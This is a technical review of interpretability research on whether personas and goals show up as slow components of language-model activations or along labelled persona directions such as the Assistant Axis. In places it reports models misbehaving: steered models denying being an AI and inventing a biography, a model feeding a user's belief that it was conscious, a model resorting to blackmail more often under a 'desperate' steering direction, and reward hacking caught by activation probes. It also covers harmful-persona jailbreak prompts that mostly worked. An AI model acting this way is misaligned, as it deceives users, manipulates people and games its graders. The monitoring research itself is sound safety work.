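Topic and register are latent variables. No single token gives a page's register, but the register influences word choice for as long as it lasts, so a model predicts words better if it encodes the register. The same is true of a shop's page template. Cagnetta and Acevedo claim that persistent latents produce long autocorrelation. A slow direction for scraping debris fits that claim as well as one for an argument's main thesis would. The forum author's findings are therefore consistent with the claim, and they give some idea of what the latents in web text are.

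The two readings disagree about whether slower components are more abstract. In the synthetic grammar, a variable that governs 16 tokens is more abstract than one that governs 4, because its place in the tree determines both how abstract it is and how many tokens it governs. Web pages don't follow this rule, since a sidebar or a cookie notice may recur from the top of a page to the bottom, while the point a writer is working towards may last only a paragraph. If the longest-lived variables in real text are often the most superficial, slowness is a poor guide to abstraction, and growth in autocorrelation with depth doesn't show that deeper layers hold more abstract concepts.

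The forum author has better evidence on this point because it comes from looking at the passages, though it is thin and covers only one layer of one small model and one kind of text. Cagnetta and Acevedo studied five models and make a much stronger case for the mechanism, but they did not examine what the persistent features in ordinary text respond to.

Both results also depend on what varies in the text. C4 mixes thousands of sites, so source and formatting produce large, lasting differences, and a search for slow directions will find those first. It could not find them in pages that all had the same source and format. The forum author expects other models to have a compact set of slow directions too, but expects the directions themselves to depend on the corpus. If so, the finding that slow components record register and templates partly reflects C4. A persona would be much more likely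 to appear among the slowest directions in conversations that share a subject and layout but differ in the character the model plays, although differences in the characters' vocabulary would appear there too.

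## The view that persona should be measured along labelled directions

A search for slow directions finds anything that persists across tokens, which in web pages was mostly register and page templates. A researcher who wants to measure persona can instead start from examples of it. For instance, they can have a chatbot answer the same questions as a pirate and as itself, then find the direction that separates the two sets of activations.

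The main argument for using labelled directions is that they help separate persona from other persistent context. When the pirate and the default assistant answer the same questions, the subject, language and layout are similar in both sets of answers, so they largely cancel when one set's activations are subtracted from the other's. Choosing directions only because they change slowly across tokens doesn't remove these other features. A label also gives an obvious way to test a direction. If adding the pirate direction to the activations doesn't make the model talk more like a pirate, something is wrong with the direction. A slow direction without a label can't be tested this way because there is no stated behaviour to check for.

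### Building a persona direction

Chen and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced this method in 2025 under the name persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give a version of the recipe. For an "evil" persona it goes like this:

1. Write two opposing prompts, one that asks for an evil character and one that asks for a harmless one.
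2. Have the model respond to the same situations under both. They used 20 situations and 5 phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 responses per persona.
3. Have a second model score every response from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, and discard those that fall short on either.
4. In each remaining response, average the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens the model generated.
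5. Average these vectors within each set and subtract the harmless average from the evil one.

The result is the persona vector. Researchers with many characters rather than one pair can instead compute the principal components of the characters' average vectors.

The same label can yield several directions that work for steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built vectors at different points in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the finished chat model. Successful steering shows that a direction affects the persona, but not that it is the only one. The field also has no precise definition of a persona, as the researchers note, so in practice the judge model's scoring rubric defines it.

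### Averaging is the zero-frequency term

Step 4 links this method to frequency analysis. Let v be a persona direction of length one, and let a(n) be the activation at token n of a response with N tokens. The signal along the direction is s(n) = v · a(n). As with the filters in the second section, the order of averaging and projecting makes no difference:

v · [ (1/N) Σ a(n) ] = (1/N) Σ s(n) = f(0)/N

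Here f(0) is coefficient 0 of the discrete cosine transform from the first section, so a response's persona score is the zero-frequency term of the persona signal divided by the number of tokens. Averaging keeps only this coefficient, which makes it a stricter low-pass filter than Tamkin and colleagues' slowest band, which kept coefficients 0 and 1.

Persona vectors are also built from this term, because step 4 discards every other coefficient of every neuron before the subtraction. Researchers who label personas therefore already rely on the slow part of the signal, and use labels to find which part of it comes from the persona. The forum experiment subtracted each document's mean, which removed the quantity that persona vectors are built from.

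Averaging over tokens loses the timing of a persona. Suppose the eight-token signal from the first section (3, 1, 3, 1, 7, 5, 7, 5) measures how piratical each token is. Its mean is 4. A response that scores 4 at every token has the same mean, so the average can't distinguish a pirate persona that appears halfway through from a weaker one that is present throughout. A researcher can recover the timing by projecting each token onto the finished direction. But if some part of the persona rises and falls within every response and averages to zero, the direction won't capture it.

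Other averages are possible. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists three options: the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt alone. Its experiments use the response average.

### The Assistant Axis

The largest study of this kind is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). Three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) played 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each character had 5 prompts and answered 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A judge model sorted the responses into full, partial and no role-play. Full and partial role-play gave separate vectors, for a total of 377 to 463 vectors per model.

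It took only 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variance between characters. The first component had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The characters fell in a very similar order along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default assistant was within 3% of the range from one end of this component, but well inside the range on the others.

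Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis, the average default activation minus the average activation for all fully played characters. It measures how far a model is from its usual persona. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend the subtraction as more reliable than the first component, which didn't separate the assistant from the other characters in an older Llama model.

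In ordinary chatbot responses, the persona components explained between 19% and 34% of the variance in activations. Some of this variance may come from topic rather than persona, since a chef and an engineer also talk about different things.

Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to deny being an AI and to take on the role they had been given. Qwen, for example, invented a birthplace and years of work experience.

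### Drift over a conversation

To see whether the persona lasts, Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. They averaged the activations over each response and projected each average onto the axis, so a 15-turn conversation became a signal of 15 numbers.

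Qwen drifted slightly during coding and writing but stayed in its normal range. In therapy and philosophy, it moved far towards the other end. All three models drifted in these two domains, regardless of which of three models played the user. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing, perhaps because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted most in philosophy. Lu and colleagues plot the size of the drift but don't give numbers. Each point on a curve averages only the conversations that lasted that long, with a minimum of ten, so some of the late movement could come from shorter conversations dropping out.

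The drift may follow the user's messages rather than reflect a slowly changing internal state. An embedding of the latest user message, a vector that summarises its meaning, predicted where the next response would fall on the axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change from the previous response with an R² of only 0.10. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. Their regression did not include the previous position as a predictor, so it doesn't compare the two directly. Successive messages in a conversation also resemble each other, which would make the position change slowly even if the model kept no persona between turns.

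The projection can recover quickly. In one of their examples, the first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection started far from the assistant end. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for practical explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection returned to the normal range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

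Models can also drift from their usual persona while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured this drift in long sessions with coding agents, across 23 models from ten organisations. Some models drifted substantially, mainly in how they described themselves and in their register. Compressing the earlier context didn't reliably undo this. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual register, even though the drift had built up over a long session.

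### Predicting harm and limiting drift

Lu and colleagues also tested whether position on the axis predicts harmful behaviour. They combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The opening response's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

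Away from that end, position on the axis gives little information about which character has replaced the assistant. An angel and a demon were about equally far from that end, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful request arrived. A classifier given only the role prompt might have predicted harm just as well, and it could have distinguished the angel from the demon.

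To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which stops the projection onto the axis from falling below a floor τ:

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one token and v is the axis, scaled to length one. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 6, nothing changes. Unlike the drift curves, capping works on each token separately. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data and applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

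Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts designed to make the models adopt harmful personas, without lowering performance on four standard benchmarks. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a reduction of roughly 50%. The researchers chose the layers and the floor by trying many settings on these same tests, so the effect on new prompts would probably be smaller. Between 65% and 89% of the prompts had worked on the uncapped models, so even after a 60% reduction, roughly a quarter to a third of all the prompts would still work.

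Capping also helped in conversations that had drifted without any such prompt. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. The uncapped model encouraged the user's beliefs. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model was more cautious and didn't reinforce those beliefs.

### Reading a trait before or during a response

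Most of these measurements need a finished response, but a monitor would ideally detect a persona earlier. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists monitoring among the uses of persona vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper that reviews this research, says the main result of Chen and colleagues concerns training. Their vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination predicted how a model's personality would change when it was trained further on a narrow task.

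In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried to measure traits before the model had written anything. They built trait vectors from response averages in the usual way, using a small Llama model. Then they projected only the last token of the system prompt, the instructions that set up a chatbot, onto these vectors. For each trait, they tested 25 system prompts, each written by another model to express the trait at one of five levels.

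| Trait | R² between requested level and score |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73–0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56–0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These figures show that a single token can carry a graded signal about a trait, without any averaging when the signal is read. Karny and colleagues compared the signal with the level requested in the prompt, not with what the chatbot went on to write, so the figures don't show that it predicts behaviour. A prompt that asks for a very toxic assistant also contains many words about toxicity, and those words alone could raise the score. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best average fit on these prompts.

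Persona measurements in a conversation depend on whose tokens are measured. Beckmann and Butlin tracked Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis in a single conversation in which the model gradually began presenting itself as conscious. Capping activations on the model's own tokens kept its responses near the assistant end of the axis but hardly changed the signal over the user's tokens. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading the user's messages. If so, averaging over a whole conversation would mix the personas of two speakers.

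Labels can also be combined with sparse autoencoders. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma-3-4B in three labelled settings: as its default assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story. They looked at features on the tokens between turns and on the words "you" and "I". In the middle layer they studied, they filtered 31,357 active features down to 225 that were common, differed between settings, and mostly remained when the prompt was reworded.

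The four characters kept many features associated with the assistant, while characters in a story lacked them in the later layers. A role-played persona therefore seems to partly add to the assistant rather than fully replace it. Danilov and colleagues also found features for an immersed, theatrical mode, which sometimes switched on without any role prompt when users expressed strong emotions. Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama drifted into it over several turns. The same labelled state can therefore have a different timescale in each model, which makes it harder to recognise a persona by its speed.

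### Attractor states

Some conversations settle into a lasting state without being prompted to. The best-known case is from 2025, when Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) recounts that over 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

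Ko and Geiping looked for such end states in a more ordinary setting. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either against a copy of themselves or against a different model. They converted each response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect the speaker rather than the topic. Debates between copies of the same model started in a shared region, then moved towards regions typical of that model. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku shifted its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

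Their separation score does not support the claim that these regions are distinct. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's own final responses. Written out for models A and B, the score is

1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the two centres) ÷ spread of A

which is above 1 even if the regions overlap completely. Two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. The reported scores run from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat anything above 1 as a sign of separation. Their repeat runs are better evidence. Selected debates returned to similar regions with three different random seeds, and models still separated when nobody had assigned them a side.

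The study measured text, not activations, so it doesn't show what kept the models in these states. Because each model reads its partner's last message, two copies that each slightly exaggerate the other's tone could reach an extreme without either holding a lasting persona.

### Personas that nobody thought to label

Attractor states also show the main weakness of labelled directions, which is that someone has to think of each label. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits models for 53 traits, using 40 prompts to elicit each, but has no vector for a trait outside that list. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that even their 275 characters probably miss some dimensions of persona. A model in an unlisted persona might still move along the Assistant Axis, which would show that it had left its usual character without identifying the new one.

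Labelled methods sometimes produce unexpected results. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma very far from the assistant end of a labelled direction, both models wrote mystical, poetic prose whatever role they had been given.

Supporters of the timescale approach can reply that slow features need no predefined list. Luo and colleagues select features only by their learned persistence, so a feature for an unforeseen persona could in principle be among them. Bhalla and colleagues also include a speaker's intent among the things their high-level features should capture. But nobody appears to have shown that slow features can reveal an unexpected persona.

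The closest precedent is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which identified a persona feature by its effect on behaviour rather than by how slowly it changed across tokens. The paper studied why training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in general. It used a sparse autoencoder trained without labels on GPT-4o's activations. One feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and adding it to the model's activations produced misaligned answers.

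*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows a similar procedure. It averages each feature over all tokens outside the system prompt, ranks features by how much training changed them, and takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each domain. People then read descriptions of these features and choose the ones that describe things like mockery or manipulation. The features are learned without labels, but the search still depends on comparing two models and on a person's judgement of what counts as a persona.

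One could test the timescale side's reply directly on Lu and colleagues' conversations. This would mean extracting slow features from the therapy and philosophy conversations without labels, then checking whether any feature follows the Assistant Axis when the subject stays the same.

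## Whether a persona or a goal would appear as a slow component

A persona can affect the model's words throughout a conversation without any part of the activations staying the same for that long. If the prompt tells the model to play a pirate, that instruction remains in the text, and attention can bring it to any later token. The persona could therefore show up in the activations only where it affects the next few words, and a search for slow components would then miss it.

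The result of a frequency analysis depends on the shape of the signal. Here are four simple shapes on a 512-token text, with the share of each signal's energy in each range of DCT coefficients. Each signal has at most two levels and no noise.

| Shape | Possible example | Where the energy lies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A persona held throughout | All of it in coefficient 0 |
| Step at the middle | A goal adopted halfway | Leaving out coefficient 0, 81% in coefficient 1 and 95% in coefficients 1–8 |
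| Burst of five tokens | A trait that shows at one decision | About 9% in coefficients 0–8, over half in coefficients 34–129 |
| Switch every 64 tokens | User and assistant taking turns | 67% in coefficients 7 and 9 |

### A persona held throughout

A constant signal is the slowest possible, but also the hardest to identify, because it shares coefficient 0 with the topic, the language and the format.

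Suppose a direction gives these average scores in four conversations:

| | About sailing | About tax |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 7 | 5 |
| Default assistant | 4 | 2 |

A researcher who has only the pirate's conversation about sailing measures a 7 and can't tell how much of it comes from the pirate persona. Comparing it with the default assistant's conversation about tax gives a difference of 5, which mixes persona and topic. The researcher needs all four conversations to find that the persona adds 3 and the topic adds 2. No filter could separate the two contributions within one conversation, because they have the same frequency.

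Four conversations are enough only if the persona adds the same amount on every topic, and it may not. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) identified neurons that marked a personality in Qwen and Llama models by comparing activations under opposing personality prompts, one topic at a time. These neurons varied considerably between topics. If the pirate had scored 3 on tax instead of 5, the persona would add 3 on sailing but only 1 on tax, and a direction fitted on sailing might fail on tax.

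In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for a related kind of constant signal. They built directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these followed whichever emotion mattered for the upcoming words, not the lasting mood of a character. The researchers therefore trained a separate probe to recognise a speaker's emotion at every token, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. On unseen dialogues, the probe scored between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 possible emotions.

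The probe barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that it had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. Any quirk that lasts through a dialogue has the same frequency as a lasting emotion, so testing on more dialogues from the same source can't show which one the probe detects. This result concerns emotion, but a persona probe could fail in the same way.

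### A goal adopted halfway

A step is easier to find because it provides its own comparison, before and after. Let the signal be 0 for a fraction p of the text and 1 for the rest. The share of its non-constant energy in coefficient 1 is then very nearly

2 · sin²(πp) ÷ [ π² · p · (1 − p) ]

This share is 8/π², or 81%, for a change at the middle (p = ½). It falls to 54% for a change a quarter of the way through and to 22% for one a tenth of the way through. Even in that last case, the lowest nine coefficients together hold 89%, so a single lasting change looks slow almost wherever it happens.

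The token at which a persona or goal changed is harder to recover. If a low-pass filter keeps only coefficients 0 and 1, the filtered signal takes about 220 tokens to rise from 10% to 90% of the change. Keeping the lowest nine coefficients shortens this to about 57 tokens, which may still cover several sentences. To locate the change more precisely, a researcher can compare the average unfiltered score before each token with the average after it.

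*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes an experiment that could supply step changes in an agent's goal. Agents first pursued profit for 15 steps of a simulation. The researchers then rewrote the original system prompt to make minimising emissions the goal and ran 10 more steps. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting switched goals well. The paper measured what the agents did, not their activations. Because the researchers edited the prompt at the top, the new text states the emissions goal from the start, followed by 15 steps of profit-seeking, and a direction for the stated goal might stay constant throughout. To study activations, researchers would need to announce the new goal in a later message, so that the change happens at a known token.

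### A trait that shows in a burst

If a trait matters only at one decision and shows for five tokens, 9% of its energy lies in the lowest nine coefficients, averaged over all the places where those tokens could fall. More than half lies in waves with periods of 8 to 30 tokens, which Tamkin and colleagues assigned to clauses.

Averaging over the whole sequence doesn't help detect a short burst. Suppose a burst lasts five tokens with a height of 1, and each token adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over 512 tokens leaves a signal of 0.01 and noise of 0.04, while averaging over only the five burst tokens leaves a signal of 1 and noise of 0.45. But those five tokens are hard to find because noise alone will also produce high averages in some of the several hundred possible windows.

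Danilov and colleagues studied Gemma's persona features and measured one group of them only on the five marker and line-break tokens between the user's message and the reply. They reasoned that models store information at such tokens for later use. They chose these positions beforehand, so their results can't show whether the features were weaker at other tokens.

Sofroniew and colleagues come closer to showing how a signal varies across tokens. They gave Claude two versions of a message in which a user says that their marriage has been going "really good" or "really hard", followed by identical words about an anniversary party. In later layers, a small difference along the "happy" direction persisted through the identical words and was pronounced at the colon just before the reply. This looks like a weak constant component plus a burst at the colon. A low-pass filter would keep the constant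 component and remove most of the burst.

The burst may be the more useful part. Over eight prompts, emotion scores at that colon correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the next 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The emotion directions also affect decisions. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail more often when the researchers added the "desperate" direction throughout a test scenario, but this doesn't show that a short burst would have been enough.

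### Speakers taking turns

Alternating speakers produce a wave whose period is the length of a pair of turns. With 64 tokens per turn, the period is 128 tokens, which corresponds to coefficient 8. The energy appears in coefficients 7 and 9 instead because the text begins with a full turn, which puts the wave out of phase with the cosine. With a 30-token question and a 400-token answer, the period is 430 tokens.

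Lubana and colleagues came closest to testing slow features on dialogue. Their method splits each activation into a predictable code and a novel code. They ran the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, through the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, then placed every token on a two-dimensional map according to its code.

In the predictable code, user tokens and assistant tokens formed separate regions, and tokens ran smoothly from early to late. The raw activations, the novel code and the standard SAEs separated the speakers less well. A conversation's path across the map was also much straighter in the predictable code, with a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the novel code and the SAEs. The method was trained on the version of Gemma without chatbot training, so the separation carried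 over to a kind of text that was new to it.

The straight paths are weak evidence because the predictable code is smooth by construction. The separation of speakers is more interesting, but most of the 350-token extracts contained only one exchange. In those extracts, the signal for speaker role is a single step rather than a wave, and every user token comes before every assistant token, so role almost coincides with position in the text. Conversations with many short turns would make it possible to distinguish the two.

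Speaker role also differs from persona. Every conversation has the same two roles, and the chat format marks each change of speaker with special tokens. Persona can vary between conversations even when the same role is speaking. An assistant playing a pirate and one playing a lawyer would presumably both appear in the assistant region of the map, and without persona labels nobody can tell whether they would appear in different parts of it.

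A persona signal can be hard to distinguish from the signal for the speaker's role. If the model represents the pirate only while the pirate speaks, the persona signal is on during the assistant's turns and off during the user's. The role signal follows the same pattern on exactly the same tokens, so in that conversation a component at the frequency of the turns could represent either the persona or the role.

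Sofroniew and colleagues found something similar for emotions. Claude represented the current speaker's emotion along nearly the same directions whether the speaker was the user or the assistant, and it represented the other party's emotion along almost unrelated directions. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the user and the assistant with two generic characters. So even if the assistant stayed calm throughout, the signal for its calm would switch directions whenever the speaker changed, and a researcher who measured along only one of those directions would see the signal rise and fall.

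### Goals along a task

Several groups have read goals or related states from activations while a model works. The most detailed measurements come from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the task the model is about to perform. When they inserted this output into a half-finished program in another language, the model wrote different code there to perform the same task.

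The researchers recorded the combined output at the equals sign just before each piece of code, then measured its cosine similarity with the output at every token of that code. They used pieces of 10 to 40 tokens. On average, the similarity declined gradually towards the end. The individual values are much less smooth. Here they are for one palindrome check, `any(w == w[::-1] for w in words)`, starting at the equals sign:

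1.00, 0.79, 0.69, 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.74, 0.83, 0.80, 0.58, 0.74, 0.80, 0.56

The similarity is lowest while the model is writing the expression that reverses a word, and it recovers two tokens later, although the goal didn't change in between. So the signal combines a slow decline with large, fast swings, and a low-pass filter would remove the swings whether or not they carry information.

Topic or format can't fully explain this signal. Sen Sharma and colleagues compared instances of the same task in different programming languages and after different earlier tasks. These instances were more similar to each other than two different tasks within the same program were. A study of persona would need the same kind of comparison.

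Whether such a goal counts as slow depends on how many tokens of code it takes to finish. Treated as a pulse in a 512-token text, a 10-token task has about 17% of its energy in the lowest nine coefficients, and a 40-token task has about 60%. It also depends on the model component. In a random set of other heads, the similarity fell sharply right after the equals sign. The full residual stream, where a search for slow directions would normally start, was also ineffective for putting the upcoming task into words.

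A goal signal can also persist without controlling what the model does. The researchers sometimes forced the model to begin its answer with "0 +", which it should have been able to work around. It often wrote a meaningless complex number instead, even though the same heads still encoded the correct task.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) studied a disposition that cannot change during a response because it is in the model's weights. They fine-tuned three small models on examples of reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a grading rule while defeating its purpose. They then trained a probe to distinguish the activations of these models from those of versions fine-tuned on harmless examples, and averaged the probe's scores over 64-token bins.

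The score fell during the reasoning in Llama and rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon it rose late when few of the training examples showed reward hacking, and stayed more even when many did. A permanent cause therefore produced a changing signal. In the harmless versions the score stayed low and steady, so a general drift with position probably doesn't explain the changes. The probe may partly respond to the style of the reward-hacking examples, since its labels record only which version of the model was writing. Bins of 64 tokens also can't show cycles shorter than 128 tokens.

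Scores for single tokens can be very noisy. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. The score of a probe applied to one token at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. Predicting from the last token alone gave an AUC of 0.720 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.913 for averaging over tokens and 0.925 for taking the maximum. Averaging suits a weak signal present at every token, while the maximum suits short bursts, so these results don't show whether the models produce a steady signal or bursts.

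Other studies sample the signal too rarely to show how it changes from token to token. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square, and probed its activations before and after it reasoned about a move. The activations held more information about the layout and the longer plan before the reasoning, and more about the next action afterwards, although the goal square had not moved. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracks a model's values through a conversation but takes only one reading per turn, at the final token, so it cannot show variation within a turn. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that linear probes could recover sub-goals from a small transformer trained on recorded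 behaviour, even though the training data did not label them. The probes near the output became less accurate as training went on.

### A test with crossed labels

No published study appears to have tested separate frequency bands against labels for persona or goal. Such an experiment would not be especially difficult. It could use five generated conversations for each of the 480 combinations of four personas, four goals, ten topics and three formats. Every persona would occur equally often with every topic, goal and format, so none of these could be used to predict the persona.

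Half of the 2,400 conversations would keep the same persona and goal throughout. In the other half, the persona, the goal or the topic would change at a random token, independently of the other two. The labels should come from what the model writes as well as from its instructions, because models don't always pursue the goal they're given. For example, in one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, the agent picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs.

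The researchers would train a probe for persona and another for goal on each frequency band, using eight topics, and test them on the remaining two. *Beyond Static Personas* suggests that many probes would fail on those two topics. The researchers should also hold out some formats and some wordings of the persona prompt. The most important baseline is a plain average of the activations over the same tokens. A maximum over tokens and a persona direction built from labelled examples, as in the previous section, are also worth including.

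In the conversations where nothing changes, the slowest band can hardly outperform the average, because it adds only a tilt, and a constant persona contributes nothing to that tilt. Equal performance there would show that the persona is readable, but not that frequency analysis adds anything. The conversations with a change could settle whether it does. A useful slow band would detect a change of persona sooner or more reliably than a running average does, and would not react when only the topic changes. If a middle band or the maximum did best, the persona would be appearing in bursts.

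All these probes use labels, so they don't test the stronger claim that a persona can be found by slowness alone. To test it, one could fit slow directions to the same conversations without labels, then calculate how much of the variance along each direction comes from persona, goal, topic and format, which is straightforward because the design is balanced. If the rival reading is right, topic and format would account for most of the variance in the slowest directions, even in conversations where persona varies just as much.

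Vocabulary needs its own control, because a model playing a pirate uses pirate words on every topic. In some conversations, the default assistant could quote a long letter from a pirate, and in others, the pirate persona could read out a plain table of figures. A probe that responds to the letter but not to the figures is detecting vocabulary rather than the persona.

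## Whether persistent context is stored or read again from earlier tokens

A pirate signal could stay steady for a thousand tokens because the model carries the persona from one token to the next, or because attention reads the pirate instruction from the prompt again at every token. In the second case, the repeated lookup would keep the signal steady even though nothing carried the persona between tokens.

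At token t, an attention head computes

output(t) = Σ w(t, s) · v(s),  summed over all tokens s up to t

where v(s) is the value vector at token s and the weights w(t, s) add up to 1. Suppose the tokens of the persona instruction have a value of 10 along a pirate direction and all other tokens have 0. A head that always gives the instruction 20% of its weight produces a flat signal of 2. A head that gives it 40% before nouns and nothing elsewhere produces a signal that jumps between 4 and 0. Both heads look up the same unchanging instruction. Heads in different layers could also take turns, so the persona could shape every sentence without a steady signal at any one layer.

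A transformer has no running memory that each token updates. When attention carries information to a later token, the information arrives at least one layer higher. Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers, so it can carry information forward in at most 64 such steps. To carry a persona from the start of a conversation to token 3,000, the steps would have to span at least about 47 tokens on average. The model can also write a word and read it back at the bottom layer, but this passes on only the word itself.

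That leaves three ways for a persona to persist. At later tokens, the model can attend to the instruction again. It can attend to other tokens, such as the line break before the reply, whose activations stored information about the persona earlier. Or it can infer the persona from the pirate talk already in the reply. All three use attention, so the overlap between slow directions and attention's outputs in the forum experiment is consistent with any of them.

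### A persona vector without the persona text

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book". For each pair of persona and task, Xu recorded activations under four prompts: one with the persona, one with the task, one with both, and one with neutral stand-ins for both. If the effects of persona and task simply add up, then

both = persona only + task only − neither

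The pirate scores in the previous section's table follow this rule. The pirate scored 5 on tax, and the default assistant scored 4 on sailing and 2 on tax. The pirate's score on sailing was 7, which equals 5 + 4 − 2.

Xu tested the rule on Gemma-2-2B and two small Qwen models with 12 pairs of persona and task. Gemma and the smaller Qwen also got 48 pairs, which combined eight detailed personas, such as a litigator and a chef, with six tasks. At one layer and one token, Xu replaced the real activation with the sum and measured how much the model's predictions changed over ten tokens. The measure was KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same. These are the medians for Gemma with the detailed personas:

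| Where Xu replaced the activation | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.072 | 0.229 | 0.518 |
| First token of the reply | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.157 |

The sum approximates the real combined effect well in the early and middle layers and less well in later ones. It describes the predictions better than it describes the activations. At the last prompt token in layer 14, the combined effect had a median cosine similarity of 0.82 with the sum, so the part perpendicular to the sum had 57% of the effect's length.

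Xu also let Gemma write 80 tokens and counted the replies that contained at least one word typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer:

| Condition | Replies with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Persona prompt, untouched | 16 of 24 |
| Sum substituted at the last prompt token | 14 of 24 |
| Persona effect subtracted at the last prompt token | 15 of 24 |
| No persona text in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

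Subtracting the persona effect did no more damage than substituting the sum. The persona words appear even without the persona effect in that activation, so the word count can't confirm that the sum carries the persona. A single activation in layer 14 evidently matters little while the persona text remains in the prompt, which may also explain some of the low KL figures.

Xu then replaced the persona text with the summed vector. The prompt began "As a thoughtful person", and Xu inserted the sum at its last token. The median KL divergence from the real persona's reply fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the sum at nine layers instead of one gave 3.01. Even the true activation from the full persona prompt lowered the divergence only to 2.64, a drop of about 13%, so errors in the sum can't be the main reason for the failure.

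Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text as it writes. This is plausible, but Xu did not test it by blocking attention. In "As X, do Y" the task comes after the persona, so every task token can carry some information about the persona, and the model could be attending to those tokens instead. The experiment is strong evidence against a persona stored in one activation at the end of the prompt, but a persona stored across many tokens would give the same result.

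### Three heads that bring in the style

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked for the parts of the model that introduce a persona. They built persona vectors for six traits, including evil, humorous and sycophantic, at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The persona direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply at the attention step of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly the same up to the last layer. The vectors show this stability across layers, but they average over whole responses, so they can't show whether the persona signal is stable from token to token.

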